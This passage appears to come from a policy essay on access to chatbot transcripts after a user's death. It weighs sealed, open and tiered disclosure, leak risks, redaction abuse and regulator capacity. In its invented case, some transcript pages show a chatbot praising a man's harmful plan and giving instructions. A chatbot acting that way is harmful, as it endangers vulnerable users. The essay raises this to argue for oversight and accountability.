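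If the record stayed secret unless a court ordered otherwise, the sister would have to decide whether to sue before reading any of it. A report from her would probably require the company to keep the chats, but without one, those he had deleted could be gone within a month. Her lawyers might get the 300 pages a year later. If she then settled, the lawyers would probably have to return or destroy the pages, and the public would never hear about the nine alerts.

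Case-by-case balancing would give her lawyers about the same evidence at about the same time. Suppose they attach 25 of the 300 pages to an important motion. Two of those pages name other people, and one contains instructions. A careful judge would release the 25 pages with those passages blacked out, perhaps two years after the death. The other 275 would stay private, and whether the public learned about the alerts would depend on what her lawyers chose to file.

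Under presumptive openness, the company might have to publish the whole record within 60 days. The public would learn about the alerts a month sooner than under tiered access and could read the conversation around them. But the sister couldn't stop strangers from reading the conversation. His former girlfriend would have a few weeks to object to a document she might not know existed. The engineers might well have kept their review to two pages, knowing it would be online by spring.

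### What could go wrong

Regulators may leave evidence unexamined. Baroness Kidron, who has campaigned for bereaved parents, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that police had downloaded Julian Sweeney's data in 2022 and were only then starting to examine it (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Figures in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) suggest a wider problem. Between September 30, 2025 and late May 2026, coroners made 119 requests for Ofcom to have data preserved, and the services complied with all of them. But in more than two years, coroners had used Ofcom only 13 times to obtain data. Some will have obtained it in other ways, and others may ask later. Still, a good deal of the preserved evidence seems to go unread.

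Tiered access can work even with a slow regulator because the other audiences don't have to wait for it. The estate and the opposing party get their copies directly from the company. The company would draft the public notice, which would come out on day 90 unless the regulator postponed it in writing and gave a reason. An unchecked draft might be too favorable to the company, but the sister would already have the scores and could contradict it.

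The more people read a record, the more likely it is to leak. The protective order in the newspapers' copyright case bars people with access from disclosing the material without permission or using it commercially, according to Bloomberg Law. The newspapers say their side has complied, but that is their own account, and someone did leak the Tumbler Ridge chats. A secure system can show who opened a file, which should deter most researchers from leaking it, but it can't stop someone from photographing the screen, so researchers would get a version without names. People who knew the man might still recognise him, so his sister should be able to keep the transcript out of the research collection and leave only the scores.

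Companies could also use redaction to hide their own fault. In the invented case, the company might mark 15 pages as dangerous when only four contain instructions and the other 11 show the chatbot praising the man's plan. This would be hard to hide, because the regulator and the sister's lawyers would both have the original. If the expert found more than a few false labels in the sample, the company should have to pay for someone else to redo the redactions for the whole transcript.

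Small developers couldn't afford a secure research system, but they can freeze an account and export its messages, so those two duties should apply to every company that runs a chatbot. The larger duties could start at a certain number of users. Europe's threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under those rules, according to Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. That threshold would be much too high, because a companion app with two million lonely users could do a lot of harm. The regulator could run one secure system for everybody and charge the companies for it. Just Security likewise suggests paying for independent oversight of technology companies through an industry-supported fund, like the one that helped expand internet access in the United States.

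Models that people download leave a gap in access rules. If a business runs one for its customers, it has the logs and should have the duties. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act already requires businesses that use high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident. If a user ran the model on a laptop at home, the only transcript may be on that laptop.

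Some families will want silence, though the best-known ones don't. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Matt and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss, all parents of children who died or were injured, wrote to Congress in April 2026 to support stricter rules for chatbots, and that hundreds of people signed their letter. But reporters and senators hear only from families who are willing to talk. A family that wants to be left alone could refuse to have the transcript published, and the notice would contain no name. Neighbours in a small town might still guess whom it was about, so the regulator could hold such notices back and publish several together every few months.

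If families can choose whether to publish, companies can pay them to refuse. A company could offer the sister an extra $500,000 to do so, and she might reasonably accept. A law could make her promise unenforceable, as Florida's does for agreements that conceal a public hazard, but nobody can force a family to publish what it would rather keep private. The company still couldn't avoid the notice by paying the family, because the nine unopened alerts aren't the family's private information.
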